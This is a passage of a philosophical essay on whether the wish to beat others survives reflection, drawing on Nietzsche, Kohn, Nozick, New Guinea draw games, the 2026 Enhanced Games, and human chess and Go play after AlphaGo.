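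One match is a rather poor way of finding out who is better. If they played the best of three matches, each independent of the others, Graf's probability of winning would be 0.9² + 2 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and the outsider's chance would fall from 10 per cent to under 3. Dixon cares about accurate measurement and therefore prefers a long regular season to play-offs. But the outsider has no reason to feel that her title rests on a sampling error, because she wanted to beat Graf that afternoon and did. Hämäläinen argues that a competition exists to find the best player in that competition, not the best overall, and that part of its appeal is that a newcomer can defeat a champion. A player can therefore fully and deservedly satisfy her wish to win without satisfying her wish to rank higher.

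Kawatani (2012), in *スポーツのエートス再考*, holds that the result of a contest decides who is superior, and objects that Dixon's argument about desert leads to scepticism about whether winning can ever settle this. The objection has some force, since the loser of any close match can point to a lucky bounce. But we can doubt one result because the referee disallowed three good goals without doubting every result. It would be more sensible to treat desert as a matter of degree and accept that most winners are deserving enough.

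### Nietzsche on keeping rivals

A deserved victory requires an opponent who could have won. Friedrich Nietzsche emphasized a similar idea in his short essay *Homer's Contest*. According to Wilson's *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking* (2005), Nietzsche sent it to Cosima Wagner as a birthday present in December 1872, along with four other prefaces to unwritten books.

The essay opens with examples of Greek cruelty. Alexander the Great had the defender of Gaza tied alive to his chariot and dragged, and the rights of war allowed a victorious city to kill the men of the defeated one and enslave everyone else. Nietzsche thought the Greeks did not try to abolish the urge behind such acts. In the translation that Troynovant's *Homer's Contest* quotes, they "considered it justified" and found an answer to the question of what a life of struggle and victory is for. Wilson explains that the Greeks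 channelled destructive strife into institutions and art, where it helped to produce great individuals. A Greek who wanted to outdo a rival had to build, write or run better than the rival did.

Nietzsche's best evidence is ostracism, the vote by which the Athenians could send a prominent citizen into exile. In the passage that Hermitary's *Nietzsche on Homer* reproduces, Nietzsche argues that its original purpose was to stimulate competition, not to protect the city from a would-be tyrant, as people usually think. The Greeks removed a man who far surpassed the rest so that the others would start competing again. They believed that there are naturally several geniuses at any time, who spur each other on and keep each other within limits, and they wanted "another genius" as protection against one genius.

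As history this is speculative, and the Athenians may have had simpler motives for voting against an overly powerful politician. But the argument doesn't depend on their motives. It gives a reason to want rivalry to continue indefinitely, with every competitor trying in earnest to win, and the same reason counts against anyone's winning for good. Acampora (2003) translates a line in which every great Greek "passes on the torch of the contest". A champion who made sure that nobody could ever challenge her again would end the contest instead of passing it on. Suits's two generals, who craved lasting domination, did much the same.

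Nietzsche is mainly concerned with what rivalry does for a culture, not with what is good for each competitor. An exiled champion gets nothing from knowing that the contest back home has improved. His argument can therefore justify an institution that keeps champions beatable, such as a league that gives its weakest teams first choice of new players, without showing that a champion should welcome it.

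She may have a reason of her own, though. If she wants to keep winning deserved victories, she needs opponents who can make her work for them and occasionally beat her. She can still be the best for a long time. On Dixon's figures, a very good opponent still had one chance in ten against Graf, which is enough for both players to start the match wanting to win. A player who wished to reduce that chance to zero would be wishing to have no opponents worth beating.

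## The view that reflection would remove the wish to beat others

A champion who wants worthy rivals still wants them to lose. Critics of competition think she would stop wanting this if she thought hard enough about what it involves. Their reasons differ enough that a player could accept one and reject the rest.

### Success that needs someone else's failure

The American writer Alfie Kohn made the best-known case in his book *No Contest* (1986). *Notes on “No contest”* (2019), a reader's summary of the book, begins with his distinction between structural and intentional competition. Structural competition is an arrangement in which some people can succeed only if others fail, which Kohn calls mutually exclusive goal attainment. Intentional competition is a person's desire to come out ahead. A mother who plays draughts with her son and hopes he will win is in a structural competition but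 doesn't want to beat him. A dinner guest who needs to tell the funniest story is competing intentionally, even though the dinner isn't set up as a contest.

Kohn objects mainly to the structure of competition. He calls competition "an inherently undesirable arrangement" (quoted in Kirkpatrick, 2007, *Healthy and Unhealthy Competition*). In *Is Competition Ever Appropriate in a Cooperative Classroom?*, Kohn (1993) rejects the common view that a little competition does no harm. He argues that the trouble isn't just a matter of quantity and says competition is more like eating lead paint than eating liquorice, though he doesn't claim that it is as dangerous as lead.

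Kohn (1990), in *Fun & Fitness Without Competition*, applies the argument to sport. Even in a friendly game of tennis, each player has to try to make the other fail by hitting the ball out of reach. Kohn blames the game when players end up resenting each other, though other people blame the players' characters. He also describes how Terry Orlick, a sports psychologist, changed musical chairs. Orlick still removed a chair each round, but he asked the children to fit everyone onto the remaining chairs, until the whole group was trying to squeeze onto one.

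With ten children, the ordinary game lasts nine rounds and eliminates one child per round, so the children play 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 turns between them. In Orlick's version, all ten play every round, which makes 90 turns. But the lost playing time is a fault of elimination rather than of competition as such, since the loser of a tennis match plays for as long as the winner.

Kohn is right about what tennis players try to do to each other, but it doesn't follow that their both doing it is incoherent. Kant proposed testing a principle by asking whether one could will that everybody act on it. "I will try to win by fair means" passes, since a player can consistently want her opponent to try as hard as she does, and usually does want it. She cannot consistently will that both of them win, but she can endorse the practice of everyone's trying to win while knowing that some of them will fail.

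This reply is limited, because people can consistently will foolish things. Two drivers who race towards a cliff to see who brakes first may each sincerely want the other to try. A defence of the wish to win must also show that losers are not badly served, and in a close match they may well gain more from the play than they lose by the result. Kohn answers that they could have had those gains without an opponent. All games involve an obstacle, he says, but it doesn't have to be another person, and he challenges readers to name one advantage that people can get only by trying to beat each other. Running and swimming keep people fit, team-mates in a cooperative game enjoy each other's company, and anyone who wants a test can try to throw further than last week.

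Suits would agree with the last point, since his climber has no opponent. Having an opponent who adapts, unlike a mountain, is probably the best candidate for an advantage that meets Kohn's challenge. A tennis player has to guess where her opponent means to hit the ball and disguise her own intentions, and neither would make sense if the other player were trying to help. A computer can supply some of this experience, and Kohn would presumably not object, because nobody fails when a person beats a machine. But then he would be accepting the wish to win and objecting only when satisfying it requires another person to fail.

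Kohn seems to overstate his case when he calls it irrational to trust somebody who gains from your failure. Club players without an umpire call the lines on their own side of the net, and each relies on the other's honesty about the shots that decide the match. Kohn regards sportsmanship as an artificial device for limiting the damage from competition. Even if it began that way, it evidently works well enough for people to keep playing the same opponents for years.

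If Kohn is right about the structure of competitive games, an informed player would choose other games and have fewer occasions to want to win. He also thinks the wish to win does harm, because each victory leaves people needing another to feel good about themselves. This is a psychological claim, and whether to accept it depends on the studies he cites.

### Where the wish came from

Kohn lists the idea that competition is human nature as the first of four myths that people use to defend competition. Other critics accept the idea but use it to argue against the wish to win. They argue that people enjoy victory because, for most of human history, rank brought food, mates and safety. On this view, those who enjoyed rising above others left more descendants, and would have done so even if being above others had no value in itself. These critics conclude that a player who learns this should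 stop treating her enjoyment as a sign that victory is valuable. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

The history is uncertain. *A Continuation of Warfare by Sportive Means* (Schwoerer, 2020) mentions the biologist Michael Lombardo's theory that sport began as a way to develop skills for hunting and war, and later became a way for male spectators to judge possible allies and rivals. This would explain why men race in front of a crowd better than why two sisters care who wins at Scrabble. But suppose something like it is true of the wish to win in general.

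The effect of learning how the wish to win evolved depends on whether the wish rests on a belief or is more like a taste. People probably like sugar because sweet foods were once a scarce source of energy. Someone who learns this may eat less cake if she had thought that a craving meant her body needed it. If she simply likes cake, the discovery explains her taste, but she still has the same reason to eat it, the pleasure. In the same way, a chess player who enjoys winning can learn about the status contests of early humans and still enjoy winning.

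Knowing the origin of the wish to beat others may still do more to ease the pain of defeat than to spoil the pleasure of victory. A defeat at the chess club can feel like a disaster, as though the loser's place in the world were in danger. That feeling seems to involve a belief, or something close to one, and the belief is false, since nobody at the club will go hungry for losing. The origin also gives more reason to doubt the wish to rank higher than the wish to win a match, because lasting rank supposedly brought food and safety, and a place on the club ladder brings neither.

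As a general argument against the wish to beat others, the appeal to its origins would discredit too many other desires. Love of one's children, curiosity and the enjoyment of company presumably have similar histories. If a desire is discredited because it was useful to early humans, then so is the desire to cooperate that Orlick's cooperative games rely on, since early humans who couldn't cooperate would have done badly.

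A critic can reply that there are reasons for these other desires apart from their history. A parent can say that the child matters. A player who wants to beat her neighbour can cite the skill and the struggle, but those are reasons for playing, and it is harder to say what is good about the neighbour's coming second. The critic is now asking for a reason to value victory, which is fair but no longer has much to do with evolution. Hurka and Kretchmar try to give such a reason.

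A desire's origin in one person's life can matter more than its origin in the species. A woman whose father spoke warmly to her only when she had won may well lose interest in trophies if she realizes that she has been playing for his approval and that no trophy will now bring it. She would have learned what she wanted all along. Learning how the desire evolved would not show her this, because her ancestors' reproductive success was never her own aim. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would therefore probably do more to weaken her wish to win if it focused on her childhood rather than on human evolution.

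### Contempt for losers

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö cheered Michael Johnson and Carl Lewis at the 1996 Olympics, but decided on closer examination that his enthusiasm was not respectable. In *Is Our Admiration of Sports Heroes Fascistoid?* (2007, first published in 1998), he argues that to admire people for winning is to admire strength, that contempt for weakness comes with this admiration, and that this pair of attitudes was at the heart of Nazi ideology. By "fascistoid" he means having this tendency, whatever the admirer's politics.

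Other Swedish critics share parts of the complaint. Tamburrini (1998) quotes a contributor to an anthology on sport who says that fans love their heroes as long as they win and despise them when they fail. The contributor compares athletes to cannon fodder because they sacrifice themselves for abstractions such as the team, the nation and the flag.

Ingthorsson (2017), in *Is Competitive Elite Sport Really Morally Corrupt?*, reports a later version of Tännsjö's argument, from 2012. In this version, elite sport is a continuing search for the genetically superior, meaning whoever runs faster or jumps higher than anybody before. Like scientists controlling an experiment, officials make conditions fair so that they can compare athletes across the years. Tännsjö thinks this explains the fascination with world records.

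Ingthorsson, who skied at the 1992 and 1994 Winter Olympics, points out that cross-country skiing and team sports have no world records. Nearly two million people still watched the 2015 broadcast of a 90-kilometre Swedish ski race that lasts about four hours. He also reports a reply by Ingvar Johansson and Jonny Hjelm, who say that sports divide athletes by age, sex and disability to match near-equals, so that nobody knows who will win. Most of these classes would be unnecessary if the aim were to find the best human specimen.

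Johansson and Hjelm also deny that admiring a winner implies contempt for the loser. People often admire losers, especially those who did better than expected. Iceland's footballers beat England at the 2016 European Championship and then lost 5–2 to France in the quarter-final. Ingthorsson thinks they may have received more praise than Portugal, who won the tournament. He makes the same point using the comedian Eddie Izzard, who ran 43 marathons in 51 days. The distance runner Haile Gebrselassie could have run each of them in half the time, but people would have admired him less for it.

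These examples show that people admire difficulty and effort as well as strength. But a critic can say that these people still feel contempt, now for those who don't try. The philosopher Bradley accepts something like this. He holds that a sporting achievement deserves admiration according to how difficult it is and how valuable its aim is, and that this doesn't commit anyone to contempt for those who fail. In his view, negative feelings towards a competitor are justified only if she makes too little effort or has the wrong goals. He still thinks that actual sports fandom is badly flawed, because it involves either admiring people for what they can't control or contempt for the unskilled.

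Bradley's position seems about right. Admiring a pianist does not logically commit anyone to despising people who can't play, and sport is not obviously different. Whether a given crowd does despise losers is an empirical question, and the way crowds sometimes turn on a goalkeeper suggests that some do.

Tännsjö's argument is about admirers, so it applies to players mainly when they want to be admired. A player who hopes the public will admire her for being stronger than other people might, on reflection, find that admiration ugly. The argument has less bearing on a player who just wants to beat her friend on Saturday, because she can want that without wanting admirers.

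According to Ingthorsson, the former skier Lena Andersson argues that once competition takes over a person's life, she has made her own worth depend on others. Ingthorsson agrees that this attitude is bad, and adds that people who train only to win tend to despise losers, including themselves when they lose. He blames the attitude, not the sport, and says he has met few such athletes, perhaps none. But he also thinks most of them give up when the training gets hard, so he would be unlikely to meet them at his level.

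The Dhammapada, a collection of verses that Buddhists attribute to the Buddha, contains an older and simpler moral argument. According to verse 201, victory breeds hatred because the defeated live in pain, and those who have given up both victory and defeat live happily. The traditional setting is a war between two kings, and a king who loses his army and his throne may well hate the victor. The argument applies less well to games, since most people who lose at tennis want to play again.

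Still, the verse fits some games. A player who gloats, or who wins at something the loser has staked his life on, can make an enemy. The verse's remedy is to stop caring about both winning and losing, which goes further than being kind to losers. Nguyen's striving player stops caring when the match is over. One reason to stop sooner, according to the verse, is that the winner has to live among the people she has beaten.

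### Twice the training for the same place

The last complaint is that if all athletes train twice as hard, their ranking stays the same and the extra effort seems wasted. This applies to training Hirsch's point that if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better.

A small model with invented numbers shows why they might do it anyway. Suppose two equal players each train for 300 hours a year and can choose to double that. Each player's chance of the title is her share of their combined hours, and the title is worth 9. With equal hours, each has an even chance, worth 4.5. If only one doubles, her chance rises to two thirds, worth 6, and her rival's falls to one third, worth 3. Apart from their effect on her chances, the extra hours are a burden that subtracts 1 in the middle column of the table, while in the right-hand column the player enjoys them enough that they add 0.5.

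| Who doubles her training | Extra hours cost 1 | Extra hours add 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.5 each | 4.5 each |
| One player | 5 for her, 3 for her rival | 6.5 for her, 3 for her rival |
| Both | 3.5 each | 5 each |

In the middle column, each player does better by doubling, whatever her rival does, but both finish with 3.5 when they could have had 4.5. In the right-hand column, they double for the same reasons and both finish better off. The competition is equally fierce in both cases, but the effort is worth having in itself only in the right-hand column.

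Defenders of sport can say that in games it usually is. Few people would choose to sit more examinations than a job requires, but Hurka's climber and Nguyen's striving player want the difficulty. Ingthorsson says that a cross-country skier may need up to 900 hours of hard exercise a year for ten years to have any chance of an Olympic medal, and that he has never known a top skier who didn't enjoy the exercise for its own sake. His evidence is somewhat one-sided, because skiers who hated training would rarely have reached the top. He concedes that many skiers would enjoy it much less, or at least enjoy competing less, if they became convinced they would never win anything. The value of the effort therefore depends partly on the hope of victory.

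The defence fails where the extra input is not something a player could reasonably enjoy. Ingthorsson mentions that extreme training can reduce a woman's body fat so far that she stops menstruating, which raises her risk of osteoporosis later in life. No theory of the good of struggle counts osteoporosis as part of that good. A runner might accept the risk because her rivals have accepted it, but if they all do, they end up with worse health and the same ranking as before.

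Doping is an even clearer case. Drugs may help an athlete train harder, but taking them is not a form of play, and if everyone takes an equally effective drug, nobody moves up the ranking. A supporter of doping can answer that records would still improve. The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, were partly an attempt to show this. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport but the results looked* (2026) describes how founder Aron D'Souza presented doping as a matter of individual freedom and promised that its athletes would break world records.

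Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that 38 of the 42 athletes took banned substances such as testosterone under medical supervision for eight weeks. The organizers paid $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating a world record. Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat a record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, about 0.3% faster than the official record of 20.88, wearing a type of suit that the Olympics banned long ago. The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports that three "clean" athletes won their events. The sprinter Fred Kerley, a winner who said he was drug-free, ran the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final. DW notes that he was serving a ban for missing drug tests.

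The event was a poor experiment. It involved only 42 athletes on one evening, the eight-week course of drugs was short, and differences in talent could easily hide the drugs' effect. The results weaken the promise that athletes would perform much better in return for the risk, though they don't show that doping has no effect. The size of that risk is also uncertain. Muller reports warnings from health experts of "life-shortening and fatal consequences", while the organizers answer that American regulators had approved all the drugs. DW points out that such approval is a much lower standard than anti-doping bodies use. Some harms would take years to appear, so the athletes' good health that evening would prove little.

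The waste argument gives competitors a reason to want limits that apply to everyone, but it doesn't require them to stop wanting to win. Both players in the middle column of the table would vote for an enforceable cap of 300 hours, and each could then try as hard as she liked to win within it. Games suit such agreements because their rules already forbid many efficient ways of winning. A wish to win whatever the harm to one's health seems unlikely to survive reflection, but few players would have to give up much else.

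### Playing for a draw

Some communities play games that no one is meant to win. The Tangu of New Guinea play taketak, which the anthropologist Kenelm Burridge described in the 1950s. Two teams spin tops at clusters of stakes in the ground, and each tries to hit as many as it can, but the aim is for both to finish with the same number.

The Gahuku-Gama, also of New Guinea, played football in a similar way. Savage Minds' *Claude dit* (2008) reproduces the passage that made them famous, in which the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss says they would play for several days running until both sides had the same score, which he calls "treating a game as a ritual". A game normally separates two sides that began as equals, whereas such a ritual brings them to a particular kind of balance.

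Lévi-Strauss relied on Kenneth Read, who watched the matches between 1950 and 1952. Read's own account, which Schwoerer quotes in full, describes a much rougher game. The matches replaced feuds, which the Australian colonial government had forbidden. The group that had done wrong started with one point, which stood for the offence, and the injured group tried to match but not exceed its score. Up to thirty men a side fought over the ball, careful scoring was almost impossible, and the match ended when the elders on both sides decided that the scores were even.

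Schwoerer interviewed old men from other groups in the same highlands. Among the Fore, players kept count by tying a knot in a string for each goal they let in and untying it when they scored one back. A man from the Tairora village of Bibeori told him that they "played and fought on the football field", and that afterwards their anger was gone. But the Auyana let the side with more goals take the disputed garden land, or the woman whom several men wanted to marry. People mostly accepted the result, though after one match the losers ambushed the winners on their way home.

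A level finish also depended on restraint. Without it, victory could breed hatred, as a match in January 1958 shows. Men from the village of Dosara challenged Bibeori because two Bibeori men had taken up with women engaged to Dosara men. Bibeori scored five goals in a row. The Dosara men complained that Bibeori had stolen their women and now would not let them score either. They fetched the bows they had hidden near the pitch, and seven people were wounded before the fighting ended.

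Such a game may need a lot of restraint. If the stronger side has two chances in three of scoring each goal and neither side ever eases off, a side five goals behind has only a (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, chance of ever drawing level. Even between equal sides, the average wait for an equalizer is infinite. Matches could therefore run for days, and to end them one side had to ease off or the elders had to count generously.

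These games show that people can play hard, for a long time and with great excitement, without wanting to finish ahead, but they are weaker evidence about what players would want on reflection. In most of the places where Schwoerer collected interviews, people played football only when they had a quarrel to settle, and a level score suited that purpose whatever they might have preferred in their free time. The players also still cared about scoring. Read thought that groups in the region wanted both to show their strength and to remain equals, and the knots in the string recorded goals that one side still had to avenge.

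Wanting to finish level is a positional desire, because whether a side achieves it depends on the other side's score. But both sides achieve it together or neither does, so it is not win-lose. A person who reflected on competition and disliked the thought of someone else's defeat could still compare herself with others. She could want to be somebody's equal and try her hardest whenever she fell behind.

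## Whether skill can be judged without comparing players, and what chess and Go show

A player who dislikes the idea of anyone losing might give up rivalry and just try to play well. But she would then need to tell good play from bad without comparing herself with other people, which Robert Nozick thought nobody could do. If he was right, even valuing excellence partly means caring how one ranks against others.

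### Nozick's villager

In chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks why facts about other people should affect anyone's opinion of himself. He answers that we judge how well we do something by what others do or can do. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball jump shots out of 150, while everyone else there sinks one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good until the professional star Jerry West arrives. A mathematician who occasionally proves an interesting theorem has a similar shock when he meets people who settle his conjectures as fast as he can produce them.

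After West arrives, the villager still sinks one shot in ten. Nozick separates a person's factual profile, which records scores like this, from an evaluative profile, which classes them as excellent, good or poor. A person evaluates his scores using the goals he was given as a child and what he believes about the scores of "similar beings", his reference group. That group can change quickly. In their last months at school, students are proud of getting into a famous college, but they are less proud once everyone around them has got in too. Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replies that such a person would not think himself especially good at philosophy or poetry. Presumably the carpenters in Suits's utopia would not think themselves especially good at carpentry either if all of them were superb.

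This argument applies even to players who don't want esteem. *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (2019), a philosophy blog post, suggests that people who didn't care what others thought would still want to feel good about what they do.

Nozick also defines a purely positional attitude exactly. In his sense, you are competitive with another person about a skill if you would rather be the only one who has it than have both of you lack it, but don't care whether you both have it or both lack it. Few keen players are competitive in this sense about everything their game involves. Most would surely prefer a world where everyone plays chess well to one where nobody can play at all.

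### Personal bests, fixed standards and beauty

If the villager practises until he sinks 30 shots, he knows that he has improved without looking at anyone else. Nozick considers consoling someone who does worse than everyone at everything by telling him that he has fulfilled more of his potential than most people. He objects that this just compares people on another scale. He is right about the phrase "than most people", but we could leave it out and tell the man only that he has doubled his score. He would then know that he is better than he was, though not that he is good. Someone who wanted only to improve would have a desire that isn't positional, though age would eventually stop him from satisfying it.

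Fixed standards rely less on comparison. A runner who wants to finish 1,500 metres in five minutes can pass or fail alone, as in Kretchmar's tests. Somebody chose five minutes based on what runners can do, so comparison helped to set the standard, but whether she passes does not depend on how many others do. Some standards need even less comparison. The villager could have worked out from his 135 misses that he had a lot to learn. In chess, a move that turns a won position into a drawn one is a mistake even if every living player would make it.

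Nozick could answer that hardly anyone plays perfectly, and that people can decide how close to perfect counts as good only by seeing how close others come. That seems right about the word "good", but it is less of a problem for a player who just wants to make fewer mistakes.

Beauty also seems independent of rank. A quiet bishop move that makes all of a player's pieces work together is no less elegant if somebody finds a finer move the next day. Originality is different, since a move is original only if nobody has played it before. Nozick allows some exceptions to his theory. Timothy Leary, who campaigned for psychedelic drugs, said that he wanted to be the holiest, wisest and most beneficial man alive. Nozick finds it sensible to want to be as wise as possible but bizarre to want to be wiser than everyone else. He suspects that the most important things are unsuited to comparison. A chess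 player could take the same attitude to understanding chess, though it might be hard to maintain during a tournament.

People can also protect their self-esteem by disagreeing about what matters. Suppose, with invented marks out of ten, that Clara scores 9 for attacking play and 4 for endgames, while Dan scores 5 and 8. If each gives 70 per cent of the weight to their own strength, Clara gives herself 7.5 and Dan 5.9, whereas Dan gives himself 7.1 and Clara 5.5. Each can honestly think they are the better player. Nozick thinks that a society with many different weightings has the best chance of avoiding widespread differences in self-esteem. A match leaves much less room for this, because the rules define winning and Clara and Dan cannot both win.

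### Whose ability makes a task difficult

Hurka's theory that excellence is difficult achievement raises the same problem in another form. A hundred-kilogram lift is hard for most people and easy for a forklift, so whether a feat is difficult seems to depend on whose ability it is measured against.

If difficulty were measured against the player's own ability, a novice struggling up an easy rock face would achieve as much as an expert on a hard one, which Hurka denies. If it were measured by how current players perform, a climb would become less of an achievement whenever other climbers improved, which is also odd, since the rock would not have changed. A more plausible standard is what human beings can do with talent and long practice. On this view, West gives the villager evidence that people can shoot far better than anyone in the village had supposed, but he doesn't make the villager's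 own shooting any worse.

This fits the test of informed reflection rather well. A fully informed villager would already have known about players like West. He might still want to shoot well, but he would never have thought that he already did. His wish would depend on facts about human beings in general, and he could fulfil it without ranking above anyone, since thousands of people may come close to the human limit. Hurka's units depend on comparison even less, because the number of smaller goals a climber must achieve to reach a summit is the same whoever else is climbing.

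Nozick's argument still has some force. If everyone's ability rose, as Trotsky hoped, the standard would rise too. Comparison is also still the most practical way to find out what people can do. But needing other players as evidence is different from needing to beat them. Valuing excellence is positional mainly for people who take excellence to mean being unusually good.

Nozick's phrase "similar beings" leaves open whether a machine can belong to the reference group. Sprinters don't seem to feel slow when a motorcycle passes. Nozick observes that people take no pride in having thumbs or speech when they compare themselves with animals, so perhaps they need not be troubled by being worse than something very unlike them. A machine that plays the same game by the same rules is a harder case.

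### What each view predicts

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The best machines are now so strong that no human player has a realistic chance against them on equal terms. The table shows what one would expect of players with different desires, and how one would expect them to respond to an engine (a game-playing program) set to their own strength.

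| What the player mainly wants | Once machines are unbeatable | An even match with a weakened engine |
|---|---|---|
| To be the best of all agents | Loses interest | Winning means little, since the engine is holding back |
| To rank high among people | Plays on | Enjoys the play but cares less about the result |
| The struggle | Plays on | Nearly as good as a human opponent, if the games are as gripping |
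| Excellence | Plays on and studies the machines | Good, if it tests as much skill |

Strong engines are also the closest thing yet to the infallible coach imagined earlier. Players who valued victory only as a measure of skill should therefore care less about results now, but there is little sign that they do.

### Chess after Deep Blue

People have gone on playing chess. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports that the largest chess website grew from 100 million members to 250 million. *State of Chess* (2026) counts 23,035,551 games on the site on 17 February 2026, excluding games against bots. Lichess, a free rival, had more than 7 billion rated standard games in its public database by the end of 2025.

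Membership overstates how many people play. Each game has two players, so at most about 46 million accounts, or fewer than one in five, could have played on that day in February. The real number must be much lower, because many people play several games in a row. Still, it is hard to argue that Deep Blue put people off chess.

The figures are strong evidence against the idea that most players needed to be the best of all agents, though that idea was never very plausible for ordinary players. A club player in 1996 knew that thousands of people could beat her, so she lost little when a computer could beat all of them. Being surpassed by computers is a harder test for the few who could hope to be the best in the world.

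Spectators still seem to care which person is best. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 for first place when chess made its debut at the Esports World Cup in 2025, though an engine could have beaten everybody there. Organizers rarely pay that much for a contest they expect nobody to watch, although a prize is only indirect evidence of an audience. Chess.com also links a boom in Indian participation in 2024 to Gukesh Dommaraju's becoming the youngest world champion. The company has an interest in promoting chess, and cheap phones may have contributed too. If Chess.com is even partly right, a change in the human ranking drew people to the game even though engines already played better than any human.

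### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol is the best-known player who did give up competing. He won one of his five games against AlphaGo and retired in November 2019, aged 36, with 18 international titles. CNN (2019) quotes him saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one through frantic efforts, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He seems to have needed to be the best of all players, human or machine.

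However, Lee Sedol had spent years below a player he thought far better than himself. Kim Seul-gi reports in *Lee Sedol* that, on television in 2020, Lee called Lee Chang-ho, the leading player of his youth, practically a god of Go and the AlphaGo of that time. In 2001 Lee Sedol won the first two games of a final against him, lost the next three and wept. Two years later he beat Lee Chang-ho, and laughed more than he ever had since taking up the game. He doubts that he ever completely surpassed him. Being second best evidently didn't make Go pointless for Lee Sedol, perhaps because Lee Chang-ho could lose.

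In the same programme Lee gave a different reason. He had learned Go as something academic and artistic, and AI made him wonder whether it was really so valuable. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2024) reports that he told the New York Times he could no longer enjoy playing and so retired. He had practical reasons too. According to Futurism's *Even if I become the number one*, he said that his nationality kept him out of the professional leagues in China and Japan, and he had already left the Korean league over how it handled money.

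Lee's later remarks make him sound much like Nozick's villager. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌* (2026) reports a public conversation between Lee and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Lee said he had been proud of playing creatively, but after AlphaGo he felt he had been a frog in a well, the proverbial frog that mistakes the little it can see for the whole world. He had apparently come to include a machine among the players he compared himself with.

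It is less clear that he minded about rank. When Lee learned that a machine was stronger than he was, he fell in rank, but he also learned that some of his beliefs about Go were wrong. He added that AlphaGo had changed even the basic concepts of the game and that he regretted not having seen more in it at the time. Someone who cared about understanding Go could be shaken by discovering such mistakes without caring who was stronger.

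By March 2026 he was more hopeful about human play. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* (2026) quotes him as saying that every move in the history of Go has carried a player's personality and emotions, which AI lacks, and that "the human game can continue". A Korean AI company had organized that event, and Google had organized the conversation with Hassabis, so both settings may have discouraged him from criticizing AI. His case involves several motives and accounts spread over seven years, so it can't settle what top players want. It does suggest that the wish to be the best of all agents is too simple a description even of Lee, who seemed to express it most clearly.

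### Better moves, and a wider gap

Most professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own choice. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the program's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 51 per cent, the player scores 97.

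Scores had stayed comparatively flat for 66 years, but they rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier. Before these programs, a game's first new move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

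About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well, so the players weren't just copying. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although players can't rely on memorized sequences at that stage, since 99 per cent of openings are historically new by move 21. The study cannot prove that the machines caused the improvement, and a program's evaluations may somewhat favour players who have learned its style, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

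The scores answer part of Nozick's argument. KataGo can rate a move without comparing it with any other human's play, and everyone's score can rise together. But this gives players a factual profile, and they must still decide what counts as good. Lee's own standing shows how that judgment can change. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, whom many consider the best player today, as the difference between heaven and earth.

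The improvement would be expected if professionals value excellence, but players who care only about rank would have studied just as hard, since anyone who refused would have fallen behind. Kim Im-hoon's *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지* (2026) reports Lee's remark that professionals now have no choice but to take AI as their model. Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) reports his view that AI has widened the gap between professionals, because the top players use it best. A player in the middle of the field may therefore be playing the best Go of his life while falling further behind the leaders. Whether he is glad of AI would tell us a lot about whether he wanted excellence or rank.

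### Human rivals and matched engines

People may keep playing because they love the struggle or because they want to rank high among other people, and continued play is equally consistent with both motives. To separate them, one would have to see whether players accept an engine of their own strength in place of a human rival. A player who wants only the struggle should be nearly as happy with the engine, if it gives her as good a game.

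People play millions of games against each other on Chess.com every day, including 23 million on one day, although they could play bots. These games suggest that players prefer human opponents, but we would also need to know how many people chose bots that day. Bots and people also differ in other ways that could affect the choice. An engine weakened to club level may play superbly for ten moves and then make a blunder no person would make. Human opponents can be good company, and games against them can change a player's rating.

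Lee's experience shows how different the struggle itself can be. According to Kim Im-hoon, Lee's only win against AlphaGo came from a move he would never have played against a person. It went against his convictions about Go, and he played it only to make the program malfunction. His farewell match, in December 2019, was against HanDol, a Korean program that had beaten five of the country's best players. According to The Korea Times (2021), he started two of the three games with a two-stone advantage, a traditional way to even up a match. He won one of those two and lost the game without a handicap. HanCinema's *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Loses 2:1 Against Korean AI* quotes him as saying, close to tears, that he had enjoyed it. This suggests that a machine can provide a struggle worth having, though he also received 200 million won (about $170,000) and was saying goodbye to his career.

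A good experiment would keep the opponent the same and change only what players believe about it. Researchers could tell half the players they faced a person and the other half they faced an engine, hide all ratings, and ask afterwards how much they enjoyed the game. They would also need to compare winners with losers. The next table shows why, using the invented values from the earlier close match, where the play was worth 5 and the result added or subtracted 3. Two further assumptions are that a player who wants human rank cares only a third as much about a result against an engine, and that company is worth 1.

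| What players believe and want | Winner | Loser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a person, whatever they want | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Facing an engine, wanting the struggle | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Facing an engine, wanting human rank | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Facing an engine, wanting human company | 7 | 1 | 4 |

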